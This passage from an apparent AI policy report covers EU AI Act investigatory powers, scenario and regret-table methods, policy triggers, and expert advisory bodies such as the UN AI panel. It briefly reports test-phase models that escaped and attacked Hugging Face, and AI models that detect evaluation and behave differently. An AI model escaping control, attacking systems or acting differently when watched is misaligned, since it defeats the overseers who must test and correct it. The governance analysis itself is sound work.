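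The Commission's power to demand information from developers took effect on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first use to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates it to 29 August. Some requests covered safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

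On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. These are good questions because officials can check each answer against other evidence.

The legal force of the requests is not entirely clear. Under *Article 91* of the Act, in the official text published by the European Commission, a developer "shall supply the information requested". According to Mondaq, a company that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems built on a developer's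 own model, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The Commission has not published the form of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, as the models that attacked Hugging Face were. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during the test phase, but does once a model escapes and affects the European market. If a court disagreed, the Commission could lose access to evidence about models at the stage when it would be most useful. The Commission has not announced that either Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law.

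The Act also requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models, as Virkkunen told ECO. Such an audit can show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but its value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

The Commission can also test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for the model's weights, the source code and every kind of access the company's employees have. It may also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass. When appointing outside experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months, which may exclude some of the people who know the models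 best.

In urgent cases the European Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates. It is building its own secure test facilities, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready and have enough staff, the Commission probably won't be able to use its legal powers fully.

European law also limits how much the Commission may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that a measure must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, and that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. For example, if officials can use a model's ordinary interface to learn whether it helps beginners in a laboratory, they would struggle to justify demanding its weights.

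In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Evaluators who stay for months can see how a model changes during training and ask staff about anything missing from the documents. METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of what such access can produce, but Anthropic's cuts to the published evidence show the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. No law requires either company to continue or to share the findings with a government.

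Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would leave out of a report, such as a warning that managers ignored. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from businesses that build on other companies' models. A February 2025 survey by Casper and colleagues found whistleblower protection in the EU and China but not in Britain or at national level in the United States. An employee sees only part of a company and may misunderstand it, so a tip is best used to decide which documents to request.

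**The White House accord.** On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement on internal controls. The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still produce useful evidence if the auditors are independent and governments see their findings. An adviser can check both conditions by asking each company who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine and who receives the report. If a company won't answer, she should not count its signature as evidence of safety.

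## Testing policies against several futures

A minister can assess how each policy would turn out in several possible futures and choose one that does acceptably in all of them. This helps when her experts put the chance of rapid AI progress anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent, so she can't base the choice on which future is most likely. Water companies and flood planners already work this way because they have to build for a climate that nobody can forecast precisely.

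### How to choose without an agreed forecast

In *robust decision making*, a method developed largely at RAND, planners start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then find the best policy for it. An adviser can do a simple version of robust decision making in five steps.

1. Build scenarios. Describe a few futures that differ in ways that matter to the decision. They don't need probabilities.
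2. List the options, including doing nothing for now.
3. Score each option in each future, in the same unit throughout.
4. Look for failures. Find the conditions in which each option turns out unacceptably badly, and see whether a change to the option would help.
5. Add triggers. A *trigger* is an observation, named in advance, that sets off a response agreed in advance.

The full method uses a computer to test a policy against thousands of possible futures. Suppose a city tests a planned reservoir against 1,000 combinations of rainfall, population and water use, and the reservoir runs dry in 300 of them. In nearly all of those, rainfall drops by more than 10 per cent and the population grows by more than a fifth. The planners can then discuss what they would do about that one combination instead of arguing about the climate in general.

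*Adaptive pathways* are a way of planning the last step in more detail. Planners draw several sequences of measures and mark the point at which each measure would stop being enough. London's flood planners maintain and raise the existing defences, watch the sea level and keep several later options open, including a new barrier on the Thames. If the existing defences would last until 2070 and a barrier took 15 years to build, the planners would have to decide by 2055. If the sea rose faster and the defences would last only until 2060, the deadline would be 2045.

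Tide gauges are reliable and the sea rises slowly, but AI abilities are harder to measure and can double within months. Xavier nevertheless proposes a similar approach for public bodies that use AI. He says their rules should work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up, with reviews every three or six months and controls that tighten automatically when an agreed condition is met. He has not tested the scheme on a real agency.

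### Three sets of AI scenarios

The simplest set of futures is in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026). Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the OECD considers all four plausible. According to Xavier, the OECD doesn't assign them probabilities, and says its projections of how long AI systems could work on a task are illustrations. A ministry can use the set to check that it hasn't left out one of the four. But the set has too little detail to test most policies. A hospital, for example, also needs to know how reliable AI will be and who will supply it.

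The British government's scenarios are more detailed. For the first version, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the ones that made no sense, and the experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, rewrote all five. It also separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people. The table gives the office's scores for 2030, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

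| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Access to models | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job losses | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The most useful comparisons are between scenarios with equally capable AI. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but in Open Frontier anyone can get models nearly as good as the best, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Comparing the two shows ministers how a country could be unsafe even if AI progress is slow.

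Suppose a finance ministry plans to retrain displaced workers and pay for it out of income tax. In the Augmented Growth scenario the plan works, because wages rise and total unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy AI is just as capable, but only half of the people it displaces find new work, and income tax revenue falls while the cost of benefits rises. The ministry learns that its funding could shrink when retraining is most needed. It could look for another source of money now, without deciding which scenario is more likely.

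Take-Off is the only scenario with the fastest progress, and it also has the worst security, so a policy that fails there may have failed because AI was so capable or because it was unsafe. An adviser could separate these two causes by adding a scenario with a 5 for capability and a 4 for security. The set also has no scenario in which progress nearly stops, since even a 1 for capability means AI well beyond that of 2026.

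The Government Office for Science left British government action out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. It also gave no likelihoods, which keeps officials from ignoring the scenarios they consider improbable. But a minister still has to decide how much to spend on protection against Take-Off, and she can't work that out from scenarios without likelihoods.

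On 26 March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa for a third exercise. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how they combined five rates of progress, two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which makes 30 combinations. They selected five:

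- **AI Stall**: AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used.
- **Precarious Precipice**: AI falls short of AGI, and nobody knows whether a breakthrough is near.
- **Hypercompetition**: several companies or states control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower**: only one does.
- **Rogue ASI**: nobody can control a superintelligent system.

Three of the five futures involve superintelligence because Cass-Beggs and da Mota wanted to examine dangers that governments neglect. That is a good reason, but it means a measure that only helps against superintelligence will seem useful in most of the futures, even though their number doesn't show how likely superintelligence is. They also left out a future with AGI but no superintelligence, because they expect superintelligence to follow AGI almost at once. A minister who doubts this would want to add a future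 in which AGI exists for ten years without superintelligence.

### A regret table

Suppose a government can wait and make no new rules; prepare by paying for tests, emergency plans and stronger defences; or restrict the training and release of the most capable models. The table uses invented figures to show the total cost of each option in billions of pounds, including harm from AI and lost benefits.

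| | AI plateaus | Steady progress | AI accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Restrict | 40 | 25 | 20 |

No option is best in every future. To compare them, the adviser can calculate each option's *regret* in each future, which is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that future. If AI accelerates, restricting has the lowest cost, 20, and preparing costs 50, so the regret of preparing is 30.

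| | AI plateaus | Steady progress | AI accelerates | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare | 5 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Restrict | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |

A government that wants to limit how wrong it can be should prepare, because its worst regret is then the smallest.

The adviser can also check how far this choice depends on the forecast. Suppose for simplicity that AI will either plateau or accelerate, and that *p* is the chance of acceleration. The expected costs are:

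Wait: 100*p*

Prepare: 5(1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 5 + 45*p*

Restrict: 40(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 40 − 20*p*

Preparing costs less than waiting when *p* is above 5/55, or about 9 per cent, and less than restricting when *p* is below 35/65, or about 54 per cent. An expert who puts the chance of acceleration at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should therefore both recommend preparing, and the minister doesn't have to wait for them to agree on the forecast. But an expert who puts the chance at 2 per cent should recommend waiting, and one who puts it at 80 per cent should recommend restrictions.

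Including steady progress strengthens the case for preparing, because preparing is the best option in that future. If steady progress has a 50 per cent chance, preparing has a better expected outcome than waiting, however the other 50 per cent is divided. It also has a better expected outcome than restricting, unless the chance of acceleration is more than about 38 per cent.

### One different score can change the answer

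An official who wanted restrictions could have chosen numbers that supported them. If preparing cost 65 instead of 50 when AI accelerates, its worst regret would rise to 45, and restricting would have the smallest worst regret, at 40. Preparing would still have the lowest expected cost if the chance of acceleration were between about 13 and 44 per cent. The two methods would then give different advice over that range, because worst regret ignores how likely each future is.

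Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy has the smallest worst regret. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, a total ban on new models, which would cost 70, 40 and 5 in the three futures. Its worst regret is 70, so the government would reject it. But the ban lowers the smallest cost under acceleration from 20 to 5, which raises the worst regret of preparing to 45, while that of restricting stays at 40. The government would then switch from preparing to restricting. An adviser should therefore repeat the calculation with different lists of options, and be suspicious if the answer changes.

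The table is most useful for finding which score the choice depends on, which here is the cost of preparing if AI accelerates. If that cost exceeds 60, the choice changes. Officials can check their estimate of it by rehearsing their emergency plans. RAND's crisis games suggest that a government relying on its existing retraining and unemployment schemes should use a figure higher than 50.

Scores in pounds also hide a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many pounds a death or a lost freedom counts for. A ministry can avoid some of these judgements by making separate tables for money, lives and civil liberties. The minister would then see, for example, that an option saves lives by giving the police more power to monitor computers.

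### Are "no-regrets" measures really free of regret?

A policy is "no-regret" if adopting it is at least as good as not adopting it in every future. Few policies meet that standard. In the table above, preparing wastes £5 billion if AI plateaus, so "low-regret" would be a more accurate label.

The Federation of American Scientists collected ideas of this kind from the 2025 forum at the US Capitol. They include government tests of AI, war games, a secure channel for companies to report incidents, and an office, modelled partly on America's National Counterterrorism Center, to coordinate different agencies. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* also recommends no-regrets actions, along with scenario planning, in a May 2026 briefing that argues for preparation over prediction.

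War games come close to being a no-regrets measure, because they are cheap and officials learn from them even if AGI never comes. The coordinating office is more doubtful, because if AI plateaus, it could spend years taking skilled staff from agencies that deal with fraud and faulty medical software. The reporting channel would be useful in most futures, but companies might expect lenient treatment in return for using it. An adviser can find such problems by asking, for each measure, in which future the government would regret it.

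Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures from "necessary bets", which would mainly be needed in one scenario. The "no regrets" measures include protecting computers from attack, detecting new diseases sooner and supporting workers whose jobs disappear. The bets include an agreement that could halt work on superintelligence, "kill switches", and plans for keeping the state running without its computers.

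Governments would normally take the first kind of measure now and only draw up plans for the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the costs of acting are "relatively modest". They give no estimate of those costs, and some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall, they recommend removing regulatory obstacles so that firms adopt AI quickly. For Precarious Precipice, they want international limits, if needed, on how much of society's work AI takes over. A government could prepare for both but can't fully carry out both at once.

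Their argument is stronger for measures that take a long time to set up. If an international monitoring system would take four years to negotiate, a government that starts when the danger becomes obvious will probably be too late. An emergency payment scheme that officials could launch in a month can wait, as long as they have already tested the software.

### Resilience and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". They expect its effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, because organisations change slowly. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and warn that confining powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure.

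Resilience has a practical advantage over prevention because it doesn't require anyone to foresee where the harm will come from. A hospital that can run on paper records for three days is better protected against an AI-assisted attack, an attack by ordinary criminals and a power cut. Resilience also keeps the benefits of AI available while governments learn.

Resilience works less well against harm that is too large or too fast to recover from. After an attack on one hospital, others can repair the same weakness. But a country can't learn from an epidemic in the same way if the first one kills a million people, and it might not get a second chance to keep control of a much more capable AI system. Resilience therefore depends partly on the slow progress that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and is probably weakest if AI progress accelerates.

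Even so, people who expect slow progress and people who fear superintelligence recommend many of the same things. Both the essay and the Canadian list include stronger computer defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A minister can fund these measures without deciding which group is right.

She has to choose who gets access to the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that restricting access may prevent misuse but also hold back safety research, while publishing models spreads both the benefits and the dangerous tools. One compromise is to give hospitals, banks and software developers early access to a new model so they can fix their weaknesses before everyone else gets it. This only helps if they can fix them before criminals obtain a similar model.

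### Slowing development

A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its latest model in November. A government can limit what companies within its borders may train, and several governments can agree on a common limit. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend the most ambitious version, in which nobody develops AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They think a world that kept AI just below AGI could be "highly prosperous", though hard to maintain.

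The main argument for slowing down is that safety research, laws and defences could catch up. A one-year pause helps only if people use it for that work. If researchers have no access to the strongest models, or governments don't hire anyone to test them, the same problems will remain when training resumes. Developers could also keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, then make several steps of progress at once when it ends.

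Slowing AI development also delays its benefits, including medicines that could save lives. People who think the dangers are unlikely will see little reason to accept that delay. Others agree that the dangers are real but doubt that one country can reduce them by slowing down while its rivals continue.

The results in the regret table depend heavily on what rival countries do. Under acceleration, restricting leads to a loss of only 20 if other countries also slow down, but 60 if they don't, because the country then faces the same dangers with weaker AI of its own. With a loss of 60, restricting is worse than preparing in all three futures (40 against 5, 25 against 10, and 60 against 50), and the case for it disappears. People who disagree about a national pause may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether China or the United States would follow.

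A government can also build the ability to slow AI development without using it yet. It would need a list of the data centres large enough to train a frontier model, legal powers, inspectors, and a draft agreement with other countries. Suppose this adds £1 billion to the cost of preparing in every future. If the government uses the powers in time, the cost of acceleration falls from £50 billion to £30 billion, and the worst regret falls from £30 billion to £10 billion. If it never uses them, acceleration costs £51 billion. With a 20 per cent chance of acceleration, the extra spending is worthwhile if the government would act in time in at least one in four cases of acceleration.

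### How to write a trigger

Whether a government acts in time depends partly on what it agreed to do beforehand. A usable trigger names a measurement, a level, the person who must act, the action and a deadline. The health minister who is considering compulsory safety tests could write hers like this:

> The national testing institute will run a laboratory trial with beginners every six months. If a publicly available AI model raises their success rate by 20 percentage points or more, and a second laboratory confirms this within 60 days, the minister will bring the testing law into force within 30 days. If she decides not to, she must explain why to parliament within 14 days. This rule expires in July 2030 unless parliament renews it.

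Requiring two positive trials instead of one reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. If each trial independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, both will give a false alarm only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if each independently has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. The minister could respond in stages, hiring the inspectors after one positive result and bringing the law into force after two.

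The level also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose a government wants new controls in place before AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing a software project that takes a person a month (167 hours), and the controls take a year to introduce. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the government has to start when the horizon reaches an eighth of a month, or about 21 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the government could wait until about 51 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the government would have had to start at about 10 hours, which the best models had passed by February 2026.

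Governments can also look for abilities that tend to appear early. A July 2026 briefing by the World Economic Forum's council suggests that advances in AI may show up in cybersecurity before they do in benchmarks. Governments can run their own cybersecurity tests, as Britain does. A policy triggered by a model taking over the British institute's hardest simulated network would have taken effect by 1 December. Such a result would be a good reason to speed up repairs to government computers, but not to restrict laboratory supplies.

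### How triggers fail

Some triggers are too vague to act on. Xavier suggests tighter controls "if certain capabilities, incident patterns, or misuse indicators emerge". This is a reasonable template, but an agency that copied it without filling in the details could argue for months about whether the conditions had been met. Numerical triggers can be vague too. A government might promise emergency help for young workers if the employment gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI exceeds 15 percentage points. In the American payroll study, the gap was above 15 points in the simplest comparison and below it after adjustments, so the trigger also has to specify how the gap is calculated.

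Others depend on something nobody measures well. The 21-hour trigger lies above the range that METR could measure reliably in May, so officials could have waited for a clear reading while the real figure rose well past 21 hours. A trigger therefore needs a rule for missing data. For example, if the testing institute can't produce a reliable result for six months, the government could treat the level as reached, or at least begin the cheaper preparations. Such a rule also gives companies less reason to make testing difficult.

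The third kind of failure is harder to prevent because the measurement works but people decide not to act on it, as happened at OpenAI after the security alert in June. Governments do this too. The European Union's budget rules capped deficits at 3 per cent of national output, but in November 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the cap. The rule was clear and the figures were public, but the ministers enforcing it could expect to need the same leniency one day.

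Making the response automatic would prevent this, but a faulty trial could then trigger an expensive law. For most measures, a better compromise is to let the response start unless the minister publicly stops it, as in the example above. She keeps the final decision, but the plan goes ahead if she does nothing.

Officials should also rehearse their response. The testing institute could send the ministry an invented result on a Monday and see whether anyone has a signed order ready by Friday. If the order is delayed because two departments each thought the other would write it, they can fix that before a real result arrives.

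## Getting advice to the people who decide

An accurate assessment of AI does little good if it reaches a minister after she has voted, or if she doesn't trust the people who wrote it. Since 2023 governments have set up several bodies to supply such assessments. The bodies differ in who chooses the experts, how much the experts can see and what happens to their findings.

### Six channels for advice

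The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final content. They publish a full edition about once a year, with shorter updates in between, and work mostly from published research.

The EU AI Act set up a scientific panel that can reach a regulator more directly. The European Commission selects up to 60 independent experts, who can send its AI Office a *qualified alert* if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then question the developer or examine the model, but the Act doesn't oblige it to. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so an earlier alert could not have led to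 a compulsory investigation.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run their own tests on AI models. Both belong to government departments and examine unreleased models under agreements with the companies. The British institute's simulated attacks provide some of the best evidence any government has, but a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

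The newest body is the American "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. Counted from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon's answers to Congress about AGI are due. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the force coordinates federal agencies and is not a conventional regulator.

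| Channel | Who appoints | Who writes | How often | Access | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks writers, governments nominate reviewers | Independent experts | Yearly, with updates | Mostly published research | Governments may use it |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | The 40 members | Yearly, with briefs | Mostly published research | Governments discuss it once a year |
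| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The panel's experts | Whenever it suspects a danger | Can ask the Commission to question a developer | The Commission may investigate |
| British AI Security Institute | The British government | Its own staff | Continuously | Unreleased models, by agreement | Ministers may act |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | Its own staff | Continuously | Unreleased models, by agreement | Officials may act |
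| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Officials from several agencies | One report in 120 days | What agencies hold and companies share | The president receives it directly |

None of these bodies can make a government act. Their influence depends on whether someone with power wants their advice, as Burnham did when he based a G20 proposal on the British institute's letter.

### The United Nations panel

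The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the only channel in which nearly every country had a say. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel summarises existing research in a yearly report and can publish briefs on urgent subjects, but it can't set rules or recommend policies.

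More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. UN staff support the panel but have no right to review or approve its findings.

The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, which passed 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The American delegation called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained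 that the selection was "nontransparent", as the Inquirer reported.

The complaint about authority is weak, because nobody cedes authority to a panel that can't make rules. The complaint about selection is more reasonable. The criteria were public, but choosing for expertise and geographical balance probably still left the Secretary-General with hundreds of suitable candidates. Either way, the opposition matters because most leading developers are American companies. Two Americans sit on the panel, but their government has little reason to help it get evidence from those companies.

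The General Assembly also barred the panel from military subjects. The panel therefore can't help the Pentagon decide how much control officers should keep over AI, or help anyone check what Trump and Xi agreed about it. It covers chemical and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists, but not by armed forces. A government that relied only on the panel would have no assessment of some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

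### The July report and its evidence gaps

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the members wrote the report in about six weeks, using data up to May, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that findings needed broad agreement to be included. Ressa therefore called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

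The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven fields, from AI science to child safety. Its most useful pages for a government may be a list of subjects on which the panel could not reach confident conclusions:

- whether AI's gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- how AI will change the labour market, including for people at the start of their careers
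- how much AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemistry and biology, and when that could lead to a deliberate pandemic
- what AI costs in energy, water and minerals, since there is no standard way to measure it
- what effects the supply chain has, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether the many existing rules and codes for AI work
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture, politics and society

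A research ministry could use this list to decide what to fund. Employer surveys linked to payroll records would narrow the second gap, and larger laboratory trials would narrow the third. But the panel offered the list only as examples, and it doesn't include the arrival of AGI or loss of control. Elsewhere in the report, the panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the omission doesn't suggest that it considers loss of control a settled question.

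*The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion article published in Fair Observer in April, criticized the panel for neglecting AGI and argued that AGI should be its main subject. It praised a separate group of experts, convened by former presidents of the General Assembly, that had proposed a global observatory, international certification and a UN agency for AGI. The panel's report came out three months later and mentions AGI only in passing, so the article was right that the panel rarely uses the term. The criticism is less fair about the substance, because the panel wrote at length about AI agents and the difficulty of controlling them. A brief on a few specific abilities, such as automating AI research, would probably help governments more than one on AGI.

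Other critics think the panel pays too much attention to advanced AI. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked why the panel's report puts frontier AI and catastrophe ahead of the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the panel found the right balance. The panel could have answered both groups of critics by publishing how it chose its subjects.

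### A brief in four weeks

The panel worked faster after the break-in at Hugging Face. It published a brief on 21 September, less than four weeks after METR and OpenAI released their investigations. Advisers could copy the panel's approach to evidence and uncertainty. According to the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with stronger systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and it did not treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

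The press release was less careful than that description suggests. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a large conclusion to draw mainly from one company's failure, even alongside wider research. On the same day, three members warned against apocalyptic language. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Bengio distinguishing what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and the press release's claim about safeguarding is of the second kind.

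The brief had little visible effect on policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed it, and that same day 22 countries adopted a declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. But governments usually take more than a day to negotiate a declaration, so the brief is very unlikely to have caused it.

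### Credible, relevant and legitimate

David Cash and colleagues, who studied advice on environmental problems, proposed in 2003 that expert advice influences decisions when its users see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. *Credible* advice is based on sound evidence. *Relevant* advice answers a question before someone has to decide it. *Legitimate* advice comes from a process that the people affected consider fair. An advisory body can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

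The British institute is credible about what models can do because it runs its own tests, and relevant because its directors can write to the prime minister. But a Brazilian or Indonesian minister had no say in what it tests, and may suspect that it puts British interests first. The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, which gives it a legitimacy that no national institute can match, but it can't test anything and nobody asked it to inform a particular decision.

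The Super Intelligence Force should be very relevant, because it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its credibility is harder to predict. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes Clayton as a lawyer and former financial regulator with experience in cybersecurity, not a researcher. That needn't be a problem if he relies on people who know the subject, and the force has already decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report. A bigger difficulty is that Trump gave the force the task of keeping America in the lead, which will make it hard to recommend anything that slows American companies down, even if the evidence favours it.

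Making an advisory panel more legitimate can make it less credible. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, describes this conflict in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, which would have made it more legitimate in their eyes. Richer countries refused because they feared that any such role would make its science less credible.

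### What the climate panel can teach

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. Scientists write the IPCC's underlying report and decide what the evidence supports. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because each government approves the summary in front of the others, it can't easily dismiss the findings later.

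That approval is also slow and political. Any government can object to a phrase that embarrasses it, and the delegates may settle on vaguer words that everyone can accept. Tucker and colleagues considered it unclear whether governments filter the reports of the UN's AI panel, but they at least have no formal role in approving its findings, because the panel's rules leave that to the panel alone. The wording can still be a compromise, because the panel's 40 scientists need broad agreement and have to bargain with each other.

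The comparison fails most clearly on speed. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years. In six years the planet warms by between 0.1 and 0.2 °C, so the first chapters are still useful when the last ones are ready. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the slow end of the UN panel's range, it doubles more than ten times in six years:

2^(72 / 7) ≈ 1,250

A system that could handle one-minute tasks when the authors started would have successors that handle 21-hour tasks by the time they finished.

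Companies hold much of the evidence about AI, whereas public bodies own most of the thermometers and satellites used to study the climate. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem that climate measurements don't have. Climate scientists agree on the basic physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger model will be able to do.

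Some of the IPCC's methods would still work at a faster pace. It publishes special reports between its main ones, and produced its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming in less than three years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups on AI publish reports every six months, with extra ones on urgent subjects, published first as drafts. Under this proposal, government reviewers could not rewrite the yearly report, but they could add footnotes showing who disagreed and why.

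The United Nations University (2025) looked at scientific panels on several subjects and recommended that such panels also draw on social science, local knowledge and experience from companies. The UN panel needs all three. Staff at a clinic in Ethiopia, for instance, may notice that a translation system confuses smallpox with syphilis long before benchmark tests show the error.

Faster reports get less checking. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its yearly report, and the panel released the September brief before editing was complete. The lighter checking is acceptable if readers know about it. A minister can order an inspection or call a meeting based on a quick brief, then wait for the fuller report before committing to a permanent law.

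### From advice to law in California

California is the clearest case of expert advice on frontier AI becoming law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released its final report on 17 June.

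The experts did not endorse any bill. But about three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, expanded a smaller one called SB 53 and said he was following their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year.

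| The experts recommended | What SB 53 requires | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Mostly |
| Openness about the sources of training data | Nothing, though another state law covers part of this | No |
| A system for reporting incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for severe cases |
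| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection mainly for employees who work on safety risks | Partly |
| Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model | Hardly |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | A state department reviews the definitions every year and advises the legislature | Partly |

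The measures that survived mostly require companies to publish or report things they already know. The main loss was outside checking. A July version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. California therefore gets more information from developers but has few ways to verify it.

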